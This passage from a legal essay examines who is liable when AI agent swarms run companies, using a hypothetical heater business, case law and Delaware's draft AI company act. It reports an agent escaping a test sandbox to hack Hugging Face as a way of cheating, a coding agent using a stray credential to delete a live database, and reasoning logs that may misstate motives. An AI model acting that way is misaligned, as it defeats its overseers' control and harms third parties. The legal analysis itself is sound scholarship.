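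If agents counted as employees, the heater company would know about both the changed part and the overheating. A court could apply the doctrine more exactly than it can to people, since the logs may show what text each agent had. But the court would have to decide what an agent "knows". A report might be in the text the agent was processing when it acted, in its stored notes, or in a database it could have searched but didn't. If being able to search a database is enough, forty agents with access to the same one all know everything in it. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge.

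Diamantis notes that few courts have adopted the doctrine outside the First Circuit, the part of the federal court system that decided the bank's case. The doctrine also establishes only knowledge. Combining the facts that different agents know does not create an intention to sell a dangerous heater, or even a conclusion that the heater was dangerous if nobody reached that conclusion.

### Policies in place of minds

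Under Part 2.5 of Australia's Criminal Code, a company can be guilty of an offence that requires intention, knowledge or recklessness if it authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this by showing, among other things, a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance". The Code's definition of culture includes policies, rules and practices, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what any individual was thinking.

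An AI-run organisation has plenty of rules, including the prompts given to its software agents. If those prompts told the agents to clear the stock no matter what, and the agents regularly relisted heaters with doubtful papers, a prosecutor could argue fault under the culture provision. But that provision replaces only the guilty mind. The act must still come from an employee, agent or officer, and in law an agent is normally a person, not a program.

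The Code's negligence rule fits the fire better. Under it, a court may consider the company's conduct as a whole and may treat a failure to provide adequate systems for passing on relevant information as evidence of negligence. The heater company had no rule requiring anyone to pass on complaints. That could support a charge that requires only negligence, though it would not prove that the company knowingly sold a dangerous heater.

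### Reading a purpose from a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) that companies reveal and form their intentions through the systems they use. She calls this model Systems Intentionality and explains it with a recipe. Someone who follows a cake recipe means to bake a cake, whether they beat the eggs by hand, use a machine or leave it to a daydreaming helper. If pancakes come out, the cook can claim it was a mistake but has to prove it, and the claim becomes less believable each time the cook makes pancakes again.

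Two High Court of Australia judges used this reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online courses under a government loan scheme. Once a student passed a deadline, the government paid the college and the student owed the government the fee plus 20%. Recruiters earned commission on students who passed the deadline, so they had a reason to enrol people who could not do the course or did not understand the debt.

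The college had two safeguards. Its staff phoned applicants about two days after they applied, without the recruiter present, and it withdrew students who never appeared online and could not be reached. In September 2015, with enrolments falling, it replaced that call with one made in the recruiter's presence and stopped withdrawing those students. Monthly revenue rose from about A$326,000 in August to A$18.9 million in December. Of the roughly 6,000 students who enrolled in this period and passed their first deadline, 86.5% never opened the course website.

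The college argued that it had not intended the recruiters to misbehave. Justice Gordon replied that companies "think" and act through systems, and inferred the college's intention from the safeguards it had removed. Justice Edelman reasoned that people intend the means they choose as well as their ends. Someone who boards a plane to Manchester to escape pursuit intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place they want to be. Enrolling unsuitable students was how the college increased its profit, so the regulator did not have to show that any individual had chosen to enrol them.

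Under this approach, a company without people can still have intentions. Edelman expressly includes the actions of "automated processes" among those a court can attribute to a company. The result for the heater company depends on its history. Its two checks suggest that it meant to keep dangerous heaters off sale, and one fire, like one batch of pancakes, doesn't seem enough to show otherwise. The case would be much closer to the college's if the company had dropped a safety test because it slowed sales, or had kept the same voting rule after a third fire.

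Bant and Edelman disagree about which systems count, and this matters a great deal for swarms. Edelman describes a system built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company". Bant thinks this is too narrow, because senior people could escape by not finding out what goes on. She would also count practices that a company has adopted through long use. Suppose a lead agent wrote the voting rule. Under Edelman's wording, a prosecutor would have to argue that the owner authorised the rule by letting agents write rules at all. Under Bant's view, months of relisting heaters under the rule might be enough to show that the company had adopted it.

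Bant's model is less convincing for isolated decisions. She says that code has no autonomy and that automated tools reflect choices the company made in their settings. This is true of a fixed refund limit. But when Claudius tried to hire a security guard, nobody had made that choice in its settings. A single strange decision also reveals little about a company's intentions.

The model's legal standing is also uncertain. *Productivity Partners* was a civil case under a consumer statute that specifically mentions a "system of conduct", and only two of the seven judges clearly adopted the reasoning. Bant thinks that two more arguably endorsed Gordon's version, and that neither Gordon nor Edelman limited the idea to that statute.

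### Offences that need no guilty mind

Parliament can also avoid the problem by creating offences that don't depend on the company's state of mind. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone working on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for fraud has applied to large organisations since September 2025.

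The defence would suit an AI-run company well, because spending limits, planted errors and tests of the whole swarm are all procedures the owner could show the court. But the offence requires somebody to have committed bribery or fraud. If an AI purchasing agent pays a bribe that no human knew about, there may be no underlying crime for the company to have failed to prevent. Parliament could close this gap by making companies liable when their AI agents do something that would be a crime if a person did it.

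Simple regulatory offences, which need no guilty mind in anyone, still work best when a company has no people. *Tesco v Nattrass* concerned one of these. The statute gave a defence to a company that had taken proper care if the offence was due to "another person", and Tesco escaped conviction because the Lords decided that the shop's manager was another person. An AI-run shop couldn't call its agent another person. It would have to blame an outsider, such as the developer, or show that the agent's mistake was an accident or otherwise beyond the company's control, which is harder if the company wrote the agent's instructions.

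### The programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court had to decide what a company knew when only its software had acted. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program written mainly by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. When the program could find almost no other offers on the exchange, it offered to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine emptied the exchange of normal offers, and the exchange's software then forced some customers to buy ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

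Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew or should have known about the mistake. But nobody at B2C2 had been aware of the trades as they happened.

The majority of the Court of Appeal therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept such an offer, and whether he wrote the program to exploit this. They found that he had set the price mostly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and held B2C2's contracts valid.

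The court stressed that the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge, quoted in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen*, compared such programs to a kitchen blender. A language model's answers vary, but making them repeatable would not help a court find the relevant person. Boonen's knowledge mattered because he had chosen the number 10, whereas nobody chose Y's answer about the repair certificate.

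Suppose a supplier's website lists thermostats at $2 instead of $200. The heater company's purchasing agent writes in its log that this is almost certainly a pricing error and orders 5,000. The people who trained the model have never heard of the supplier, the developer built a general purchasing agent, and the owner only told it to buy cheaply. None of them knew about the mistake, but the agent's log shows the recognition of it that a court would look for in a human buyer. If the court considered only what the humans knew when they set up the agent, the company might keep a bargain that it would have lost if a human buyer had placed the order.

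Part of the majority's approach would still work. If the owner learned on Monday that the agent was exploiting pricing errors and left it running, the owner would have the relevant knowledge for Tuesday's orders. The dissent is more useful for the first order. *Algorithmic Contracts* reports that Judge Mance, dissenting, would have allowed a court to set a contract aside if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person. A court can apply this test without finding a programmer, but only to decide whether the contract should stand. The test does not establish that the company was dishonest.

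The UK Supreme Court said in 2018 that courts would "no doubt" be able to identify the governing mind of robots, as they do for companies. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* points out that no UK court had yet needed to, and that the programmer's knowledge may be the wrong thing to examine when machine learning made the decision.

### Diamantis's employed algorithms

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed a more general solution. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he warned that if companies are liable only for what employees do and think, they have a reason to replace employees with algorithms before the algorithms are safe. A bank might be liable if its traders used inside information but not if its trading program did.

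One of his proposals, in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, is that a company's mind could include its algorithms. He adapts this from a philosophical theory that a person's mind can include things outside the brain, such as a calculator, if they assist thought enough. Under his proposal, a court would treat a company that uses algorithms in employees' roles as having the same state of mind as a company whose employees behaved the same way.

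*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) treats an algorithm's conduct as a company's when the company "employs" the algorithm, meaning that it has substantial control over the algorithm and gains substantial benefits from it. Diamantis requires both because he finds each too broad alone. Under this definition, the company is liable for harm the algorithm causes as if a human employee had caused it.

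These proposals would change the result for the heater company. The company controls and benefits from all forty agents, so a court could count them as employees. A court that also accepted collective knowledge could find that the company knew about both the part and the overheating. The proposals are appealing largely because judges could apply them without making the agents legal persons.

But control is often divided. The model's supplier can change how every agent behaves and earns money each time one runs, so it might count as an employer too. The comparison with human employees can also mislead. A person who approved a heater with an overheating report open on the desk would look reckless or dishonest, but a model might have missed the same report because it was in the middle of a long text. A court that judged the model as it would a person could mistake a technical fault for bad intent.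 Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, sets out criteria for any such rule and concludes that most of the available approaches fail them.

Mukherjee and Chang prefer to treat the AI's behaviour as evidence about the humans behind it. A court would examine what goals the system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as stand-ins for intent, foresight and reasonable care. It would then examine how developers, deployers and users each influenced the result. In their example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent starts other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was innocent, but the court could still examine whether the developer had given the agent any safeguard against such copying. This approach doesn't require the court to imagine a human employee in the AI's place, but it depends heavily on good evidence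 of how the system worked.

### Whether logs could prove intent

AI-run organisations seem to offer excellent evidence, because many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Few human managers record a reason for every decision. A prosecutor might find an entry in which Y notes an open complaint and approves the heater anyway.

The amount of text is an obstacle. If each of the heater company's 40,000 daily decisions produced 500 words of reasoning, one day's log would contain 20 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would cover 120,000, so about 167 people would need a full working day to read it. Investigators would have to search the log or have another model read it, but models still often fail to find the decisive mistake in much shorter logs.

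The company would make 14.6 million decisions a year. If only one log entry in 100,000 happened to contain a sentence that sounded guilty, such as "the customer is unlikely to notice", a search would find 146 of them. A prosecutor could probably find a few damning lines in the logs of any large company, including an honest one. In a fair investigation, investigators would have to report how they searched the logs and how often similar entries led to harmless decisions.

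An entry that is clearly about the heater may also misstate why Y approved it. Human witnesses lie too, but courts have long experience of judging them. If Y wrote that meeting the sales target mattered more than the complaint, the investigator could check this by rerunning the decision repeatedly without the target. If Y approved the heater just as often, the sentence would explain little about the decision, even if it sounded incriminating. The absence of incriminating sentences is equally unreliable as evidence of innocence, because a developer that penalised agents for writing suspicious reasoning might get cleaner logs without better decisions.

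Even a faithful log would show only what happened in one agent. The prosecutor would still need an attribution rule to connect Y's reasoning to the company, and most existing rules would not apply because Y is not a person. Under systems intentionality, the log would be one piece of evidence about how the company worked. Gordon's other examples include scripts, complaint processes, audit results and the default settings of automated programs. The strongest evidence against the college was that it had removed safeguards it knew were effective, and an internal presentation had called them "unnecessary barriers".

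The version history of the heater company's prompts and permissions could therefore be better evidence than its reasoning logs. An entry showing that someone removed the complaint check on 3 May, after a memo about slow sales, is easy to read and hard to explain away. It would also show who made the change, unless several people or agents shared a credential.

All this depends on the prosecutor being able to get the records. The company holds most of them and could set them to delete after 30 days. Some model suppliers show their customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the full text may be with a supplier in another country, if anyone has kept it. If agents come to exchange numbers instead of sentences, as Dwarkesh Patel expects, a court may be unable to read their messages.

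Shifting the burden of proof would help when records are missing. Delaware's draft bill contains presumptions about a company's knowledge and intent, and Bant would require a company to prove that its system went wrong by mistake. The company would then have good reason to keep its logs, since without them it might be unable to show that the relisting was an accident.

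## Making the people behind the agents pay

To win compensation for the burned house in a civil court, the customer only has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, and does not have to prove that the heater company had a guilty mind. The easiest claim is against the company, because the seller of a dangerous heater normally owes its buyer compensation whether people or AI agents put the heater on sale. But if the company has only $100,000 to put towards the $2 million, the customer's lawyer will look for someone richer, such as the owner, the developer that assembled the forty agents, or the supplier of the model they run on.

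| Route | What the customer must prove | Owner | Developer | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | A promise to the customer, and a breach of it | Only after a personal promise | No, its contract is with the company | No, for the same reason |
| **Negligence** | A duty, carelessness, and foreseeable harm that resulted | Yes, for the owner's own careless decisions | If it knew of a flaw and gave no warning | Rarely |
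| **Vicarious liability** | A wrong by an employee in the course of work | No, the company is the employer | Only if it runs the agents itself | No |
| **Product liability** | A defect that caused the harm | No | Perhaps, as maker of the software | Perhaps, as maker of a component |
| **Partnership** | That people ran the business together for profit | Only if nobody registered a company | Only if it shared profits and control | Almost certainly not |

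### Promises made by software

A program can make a binding contract. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that courts must still decide when an action is attributable. They would probably borrow from agency law, which separates actual authority (what the company allowed) from apparent authority (what the company's words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe it had allowed).

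Suppose an owner forbids an AI sales agent from offering guarantees, but the agent is listed on the company's website as "Guarantee Manager" and promises a customer that the company will pay for any fire damage. The agent had no actual authority to promise this, but the customer could reasonably rely on the title, so a permission setting that customers can't see would be a poor defence for the owner.

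All this binds only the company, not the people behind it. The company could try to recover its losses from the developer, and according to Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world*, contracts will probably remain the main way for businesses to divide the risks of AI. But software firms often cap what they owe, for example at a year's fees. If the company paid its developer $60,000 a year, such a cap would limit its recovery to 3% of the cost of the fire.

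### Careless answers and careless design

A customer can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant, but must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the defendant should have foreseen.

The best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was of this kind. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The Civil Resolution Tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated part of a website as a separate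 legal entity. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also argued its case badly, because it relied on contract terms that it never produced. It gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not examine the chatbot's design or testing. The tribunal inferred a lack of reasonable care mainly from the wrong answer and from the airline's failure to explain why a customer should have checked one page against another. A company with records of thousands of tests would have had more evidence to offer in its defence.

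Moffatt sued the company that ran the chatbot. To recover money from the heater company's owner, the customer has to show that the owner was personally careless, because owners do not normally owe their company's debts. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the earlier invented example, reviewing a relisting cost $15 and prevented an average of $100 in damage, so an owner who chose to skip the reviews would fail Hand's test. The company could lose only $100,000, but that limit would not help the owner, because the test counts everything the customer lost.

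The fullest recent guidance on the liability of developers and model suppliers comes from England. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind courts, which have decided few such cases. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. On this view, more autonomy makes a developer's liability more likely, whereas Matthias thought that learning machines would free their makers from responsibility.

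The heater company's developer could foresee that its agents would sometimes fail to pass things on, so it would want to show that it had warned the owner. The model supplier is in a stronger position. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce found that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain.

The customer must also prove that the carelessness caused the fire, usually by showing that the fire would not have happened without it. Suppose three firms had each carelessly built one of X, Y and Z, and all three agents wrongly approved the heater. Two votes were enough, so each firm could point out that the heater would still have gone on sale without its agent's vote. In some cases English courts instead accept proof that each careless party "materially contributed to the damage". Mishcon de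 Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce saw no reason in principle why courts could not do the same for AI. A court can also reduce the damages if the customer was partly at fault, for example by using the heater after it began to smell of burning.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as bill AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. That wording covers the supplier, the developer and the heater company. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the agents' decision, which in practice is often nearly the same as arguing that the agents made it by themselves. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban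 "narrow but targeted". It probably makes the most difference against a defendant who could foresee the harm and would otherwise have blamed the software.

### Agents as employees

Employers are liable for their employees in civil cases too, however carefully they chose and supervised them. This rule would help the customer, because an employee who kept overheating reports from the people approving a sale would look plainly careless. But the rule applies only when someone else has committed a legal wrong, and in law software cannot commit one. The taskforce therefore concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI under English law, though an employer can be liable for a person who misuses one. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) says it is plausible that US courts could extend the rule to AI agents acting for their designers or users.

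Even then, the customer could claim only against the business the agents worked for, the heater company, which has already run out of money. The developer could be liable if it ran the agents itself, as Andon Labs does at its San Francisco shop.

Some duties have a similar effect even when no employee is at fault. An employer cannot delegate its duty to provide a safe system of work, and a hospital cannot delegate its duty to treat patients safely. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's view that whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm an AI causes, even if using the AI was not careless. A warehouse worker burned by the faulty heater could use this argument against the heater company, but a customer probably could not.

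### Software as a product

Under product liability law in the United States, a commercial seller is strictly liable, meaning liable however careful it was, if a defect in a product's design, manufacture or accompanying information injures someone in foreseeable use. A heater is a product, although states differ on whether strict liability covers used goods. Forty agents are less clearly a product, because American courts have often treated software as a service.

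The EU has settled that point in its revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

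Under the directive, the developer would be the manufacturer of the software, and the model supplier would be the manufacturer of a component. Neither could avoid liability just because the defect arrived later in an update it controlled. The directive doesn't cover the owner, who makes nothing, but the heater company could count as a manufacturer if its repair substantially changed the heater.

The heater burned the house down and the agents only let someone sell it, so a court might reasonably decide that the customer should sue over the heater rather than the agents. The directive also covers only individuals, and only for injury, damage to private property and lost private data. A café that loses money because a purchasing agent ordered 120 eggs has to rely on its contract. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but dropped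 it.

### When nobody registered a company

A lone owner who never registers a company personally owes all the business's debts. In most of the United States, people who run a business together for profit are partners, even if they never meant to be, and a creditor can pursue any of them for the whole debt.

The closest precedent for a swarm is a trading platform that ran on code. In 2021 the founders of bZeroX, whose software let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrencies, transferred control to holders of a digital token, who voted on changes. This group, later called Ooki DAO, was not registered as a legal entity. The US derivatives regulator sued it for offering illegal trading and served the papers through its website's help chat and a post in its online forum. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022), a federal judge in California held that token holders who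 voted had formed an unincorporated association, which the regulator could sue. Nobody appeared in its defence, and in 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and close its website.

That judgment was against the organisation, so it did not establish what each voter owed. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of the same platform sued after a thief stole about $55 million, claiming that the platform's token holders were partners. Another Californian judge decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue.

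These cases would be useful against people who vote on a swarm's rules and share its profits, but they do not help against the owner of a registered company. A developer that took a share of the profits and helped run the business might count as a partner, but a supplier that charges for each use of its model would not.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent taking a cybersecurity test escaped its closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human had told it to do this. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test.

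It is easier to say who was responsible here than in the heater case, because OpenAI developed, supplied and used the agent. Finding a legal claim that fits is harder. Hugging Face had not bought the agent, so it had no claim as a customer, and as a company it could not use the EU directive. Vicarious liability would need a human wrongdoer. The remaining option is negligence. OpenAI was testing the agent's ability to hack, so it would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. But English and American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion may well count as one.

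Hacking law may not be a workable alternative, because the main US statute requires intentional access. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that neither civil nor criminal hacking laws extend well to agents (reported by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*). Gabriel Weil, another law professor, similarly warned that existing law might hold nobody liable for an agent's act, even if a person who did the same would be a criminal (reported by Stanciuc, 2026, in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

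In response to the incident, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He thinks existing law should be tried before Congress writes more, and that "audit trails tell the real story" when companies claim to have lost control of a system.

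*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) connects this with Ferguson's 2024 dissent in an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that the provider of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the tool to break the law. By that standard, he would probably hold the heater company responsible for its agents, but not the model supplier. Brinsa stresses that these are Chairman Ferguson's views and that no court or statute has adopted them.

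Ferguson's comparison works for agents that follow instructions, but in April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, broke its written safety rules. It found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database in about nine seconds. PocketOS had left the credential in that file, and its cloud provider did not ask for confirmation before deleting the data. Nobody had told the agent to delete the database, so a court would still have to divide the loss between PocketOS, the agent's developer and the cloud provider.

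### Strict liability or negligence

Two proposals in Congress differ on when developers should be liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make them liable for harm even if they took reasonable care.

One argument for strict liability is that nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) points out that judges would have to set the standard although they know less about the technology than developers do. An essay in the magazine Noema adds that a developer who takes all the usual precautions will probably escape liability, even if its engineers know the precautions are unlikely to work.

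Economists have another argument for strict liability, which applies even when courts set the standard of care perfectly. Suppose the heater company pays for every review, and the reviews catch half of the dangerous heaters. One relisting in 20,000 still causes a $2 million fire, an average of $100 per relisting. If the company earns $60 on each heater before paying $15 for the review, it makes a $45 profit while imposing $100 of expected damage on its customers. Under a negligence rule, the company owes nothing because it was careful, so it keeps selling. Strict liability would make it pay for the fires, so it would have to stop selling repaired heaters or find a better check.

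The main objection to strict liability is that it can also drive out useful products, since a seller pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo expects courts to reject strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security. A claimant doesn't always need to examine the inside of a model to prove negligence. Anat Lior, also a law professor, argues that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

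Strict liability also leaves open who should bear it. A supplier whose model runs in thousands of businesses cannot decide how many heaters one of them sells, but that business can. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger against whoever runs the agents, provided they can pay. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI ran the test agent that escaped, so Trahan's rule looks more reasonable there than for a model supplier whose customer wrote a bad voting rule.

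The law on animals offers a compromise. Farrar describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is accountable for them. Harmless systems with owners are like Pomeranians, dangerous ones with owners are like pit bulls, and dangerous ones with no accountable owner are like wolves. The Hugging Face intrusion seems closer to an escaped pit bull than to the wolf Farrar compares it to, because everyone knew whose agent it was. Traditionally, the common law made a dog's keeper strictly liable only if the keeper already knew the dog was dangerous. A similar rule for AI would make the developer liable for the first break-in only if it had been negligent, and for later ones however careful it had been.

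### What insurers can price

Insurers can spread a loss that no single defendant could pay, but many have been wary of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude claims linked to AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a single mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

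The arithmetic supports him. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $2 million claim. It should expect 100 claims a year, costing $200 million, or $20,000 per business. If the claims are independent, there will almost never be more than about 130 in a year, so $260 million is nearly always enough. But if all the businesses run on the same model, and a flaw causes a claim at every one of them in one year out of a hundred, the average cost is the same but the bad year costs $20 billion. The insurer would have to charge for the capital needed to cover that year's claims, or refuse to insure the businesses.

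An insurer that did cover the heater company could improve the company's behaviour. At ten relistings a day, the company should expect 0.365 costly errors a year without reviews, so a fair annual premium would be at least $730,000. Reviews would halve the premium and cost about $55,000. The discount would make reviews worth paying for, even though the company has only $100,000 to lose. But an owner with so little at stake would never buy such a policy voluntarily, so the law would have to make it compulsory.

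## Companies that the law would let an AI manage

Existing law may already let an owner have software run a company. In the United States, a limited liability company (LLC) works under an operating agreement, a contract that can replace most of the rules the law would otherwise apply. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since the mid-2010s that this contract can commit an LLC to follow an algorithm's decisions. The algorithm would manage the company without becoming a legal person, and the LLC itself would own property, enter contracts and appear in court.

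Bayern also described how such a company could lose its last human:

1. Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member, as the law calls an LLC's owners.
2. The operating agreement obliges the company to follow the algorithm.
3. The member transfers the algorithm and some money to the company.
4. The member resigns, and nobody takes their place.

The company would then have no owner who could instruct the software or switch it off. The resignation is the doubtful step, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a while, often 90 days. Bayern replies that a carefully written agreement might avoid this in some states, or that two LLCs could each become the only member of the other. Other legal scholars doubt that judges would accept either arrangement, and no court appears to have ruled on them. Committing a company to an algorithm while a human stays on as its member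 is legally much safer, and the heater company's owner could probably do it already.

Some legislatures have given legal recognition to blockchain organisations like The DAO. Since 2021 Wyoming has let a DAO register as a kind of LLC if someone can update its code. The original law let founders declare the organisation "algorithmically managed". The Marshall Islands passed a similar law in 2022. Registration protects token holders from the claim made in the bZx case, that they were partners who owed all the organisation's debts. But these laws are mostly written for organisations with fixed code and people who vote with tokens. Delaware's proposal is unusual, as Quinn notes, because it would let an AI agent manage a company.

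### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware has a financial interest in new kinds of company. According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, taxes and fees on the more than two million companies registered there bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Under a proposed law, an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, would pay $1,000 a year. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the proposal's principal drafter. The 2 June text of the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) has one chapter on the AIC and another on a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can suspend some of its rules.

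An AI agent manages an AIC, and a single member owns it. The draft defines an AI agent as a software system that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and pursues "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The member may be a person or an ordinary Delaware company but not another AIC, and an AIC that loses its member must dissolve. These rules block both of Bayern's routes to a company without humans. They may leave a third open, because the draft does not prohibit an AIC from owning an LLC that owns another AIC.

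The company may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Its founding certificate must describe the business in reasonable detail, and its powers extend only to that business.

The AI manager runs the business as the company's agent and must document every action in a signed record. A human manager would normally owe the company duties of loyalty and care, but the draft places these on the member and doesn't mention them for the AI. Only the member may sue in the company's name, so it is hard to see who would enforce the member's duties while the company is running. That rule also conflicts with Zeberkiewicz's remark to Spotlight Delaware that the AI agents could file lawsuits as well as defend them.

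### What the company knows and intends

Most attribution rules depend on an employee or a director having known something, so they fail for a company without people. Under section 81-103 of the draft, a court would instead presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. The court would also presume that the agent intended everything it did or directed, and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen.

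The words "can derive" are broad. Any capable model could work out that a $2 thermostat was mispriced, so a court could presume that the heater company knew this when its agent ordered 5,000 of them, even if the agent had written nothing about it. The law would also treat a company as knowing more after it switched to a more capable model.

The draft does not set out how a company could rebut these presumptions. The company might rerun the decision 200 times and show that the agent nearly always missed the relevant point. But that would prove only what the agent usually notices, and the test is what it *can* work out.

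Prosecutors could probably make less use of them. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because the jury might have thought it had to accept this even though the prosecution had to prove intent. The presumption in the draft is very similar, so it should be less open to challenge in a claim for damages than in a criminal trial. It also covers only the agent and the company, so the ordinary rules still apply to the member's knowledge.

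### Capital in return for a shield

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial for its liability shield, which he compared to that of any LLC. Section 81-303 goes a little further. It includes the usual rule that a company's debts are its own, but it also stops creditors from reaching an owner by arguing that the company was merely the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. Creditors would be tempted to use both arguments against someone who writes the prompts that a company runs on.

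The member has this extra protection only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it acted. Part of that test is arithmetic:

total assets > total liabilities + *M*

cash and cash equivalents ≥ *M*

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, *M*, and the draft gives no figure. The liabilities include contingent ones, which may or may not fall due. The company must also be able to pay its debts on time and stay in business, and it must have enough capital for its type of business. It may not pay out profits if that would leave it short. This meets one objection to the A-corp, that its owner could take the money out before a court reached it.

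Even if the company has enough capital, the member is liable if it uses the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft counts a violation as wilful if the person should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, which is closer to carelessness than the word suggests. The member is also liable if it allows business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. If the heater company's certificate mentioned only new heaters, an owner who failed to notice that the company had been selling repaired ones for months would lose the liability shield for those sales.

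### The supervised trial

At first, an AIC could exist only inside the sandbox. A committee with ten voting members, including the state's Attorney General and Chief Justice, would decide which companies to admit. It could exempt them from a particular Delaware rule only if the agency that enforces that rule agreed. The companies would still be subject to criminal law, consumer protection law and claims for damages.

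Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close after 30 months, so a company that registered more than six months after it opened might not get the full 24. The act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the General Assembly extended it.

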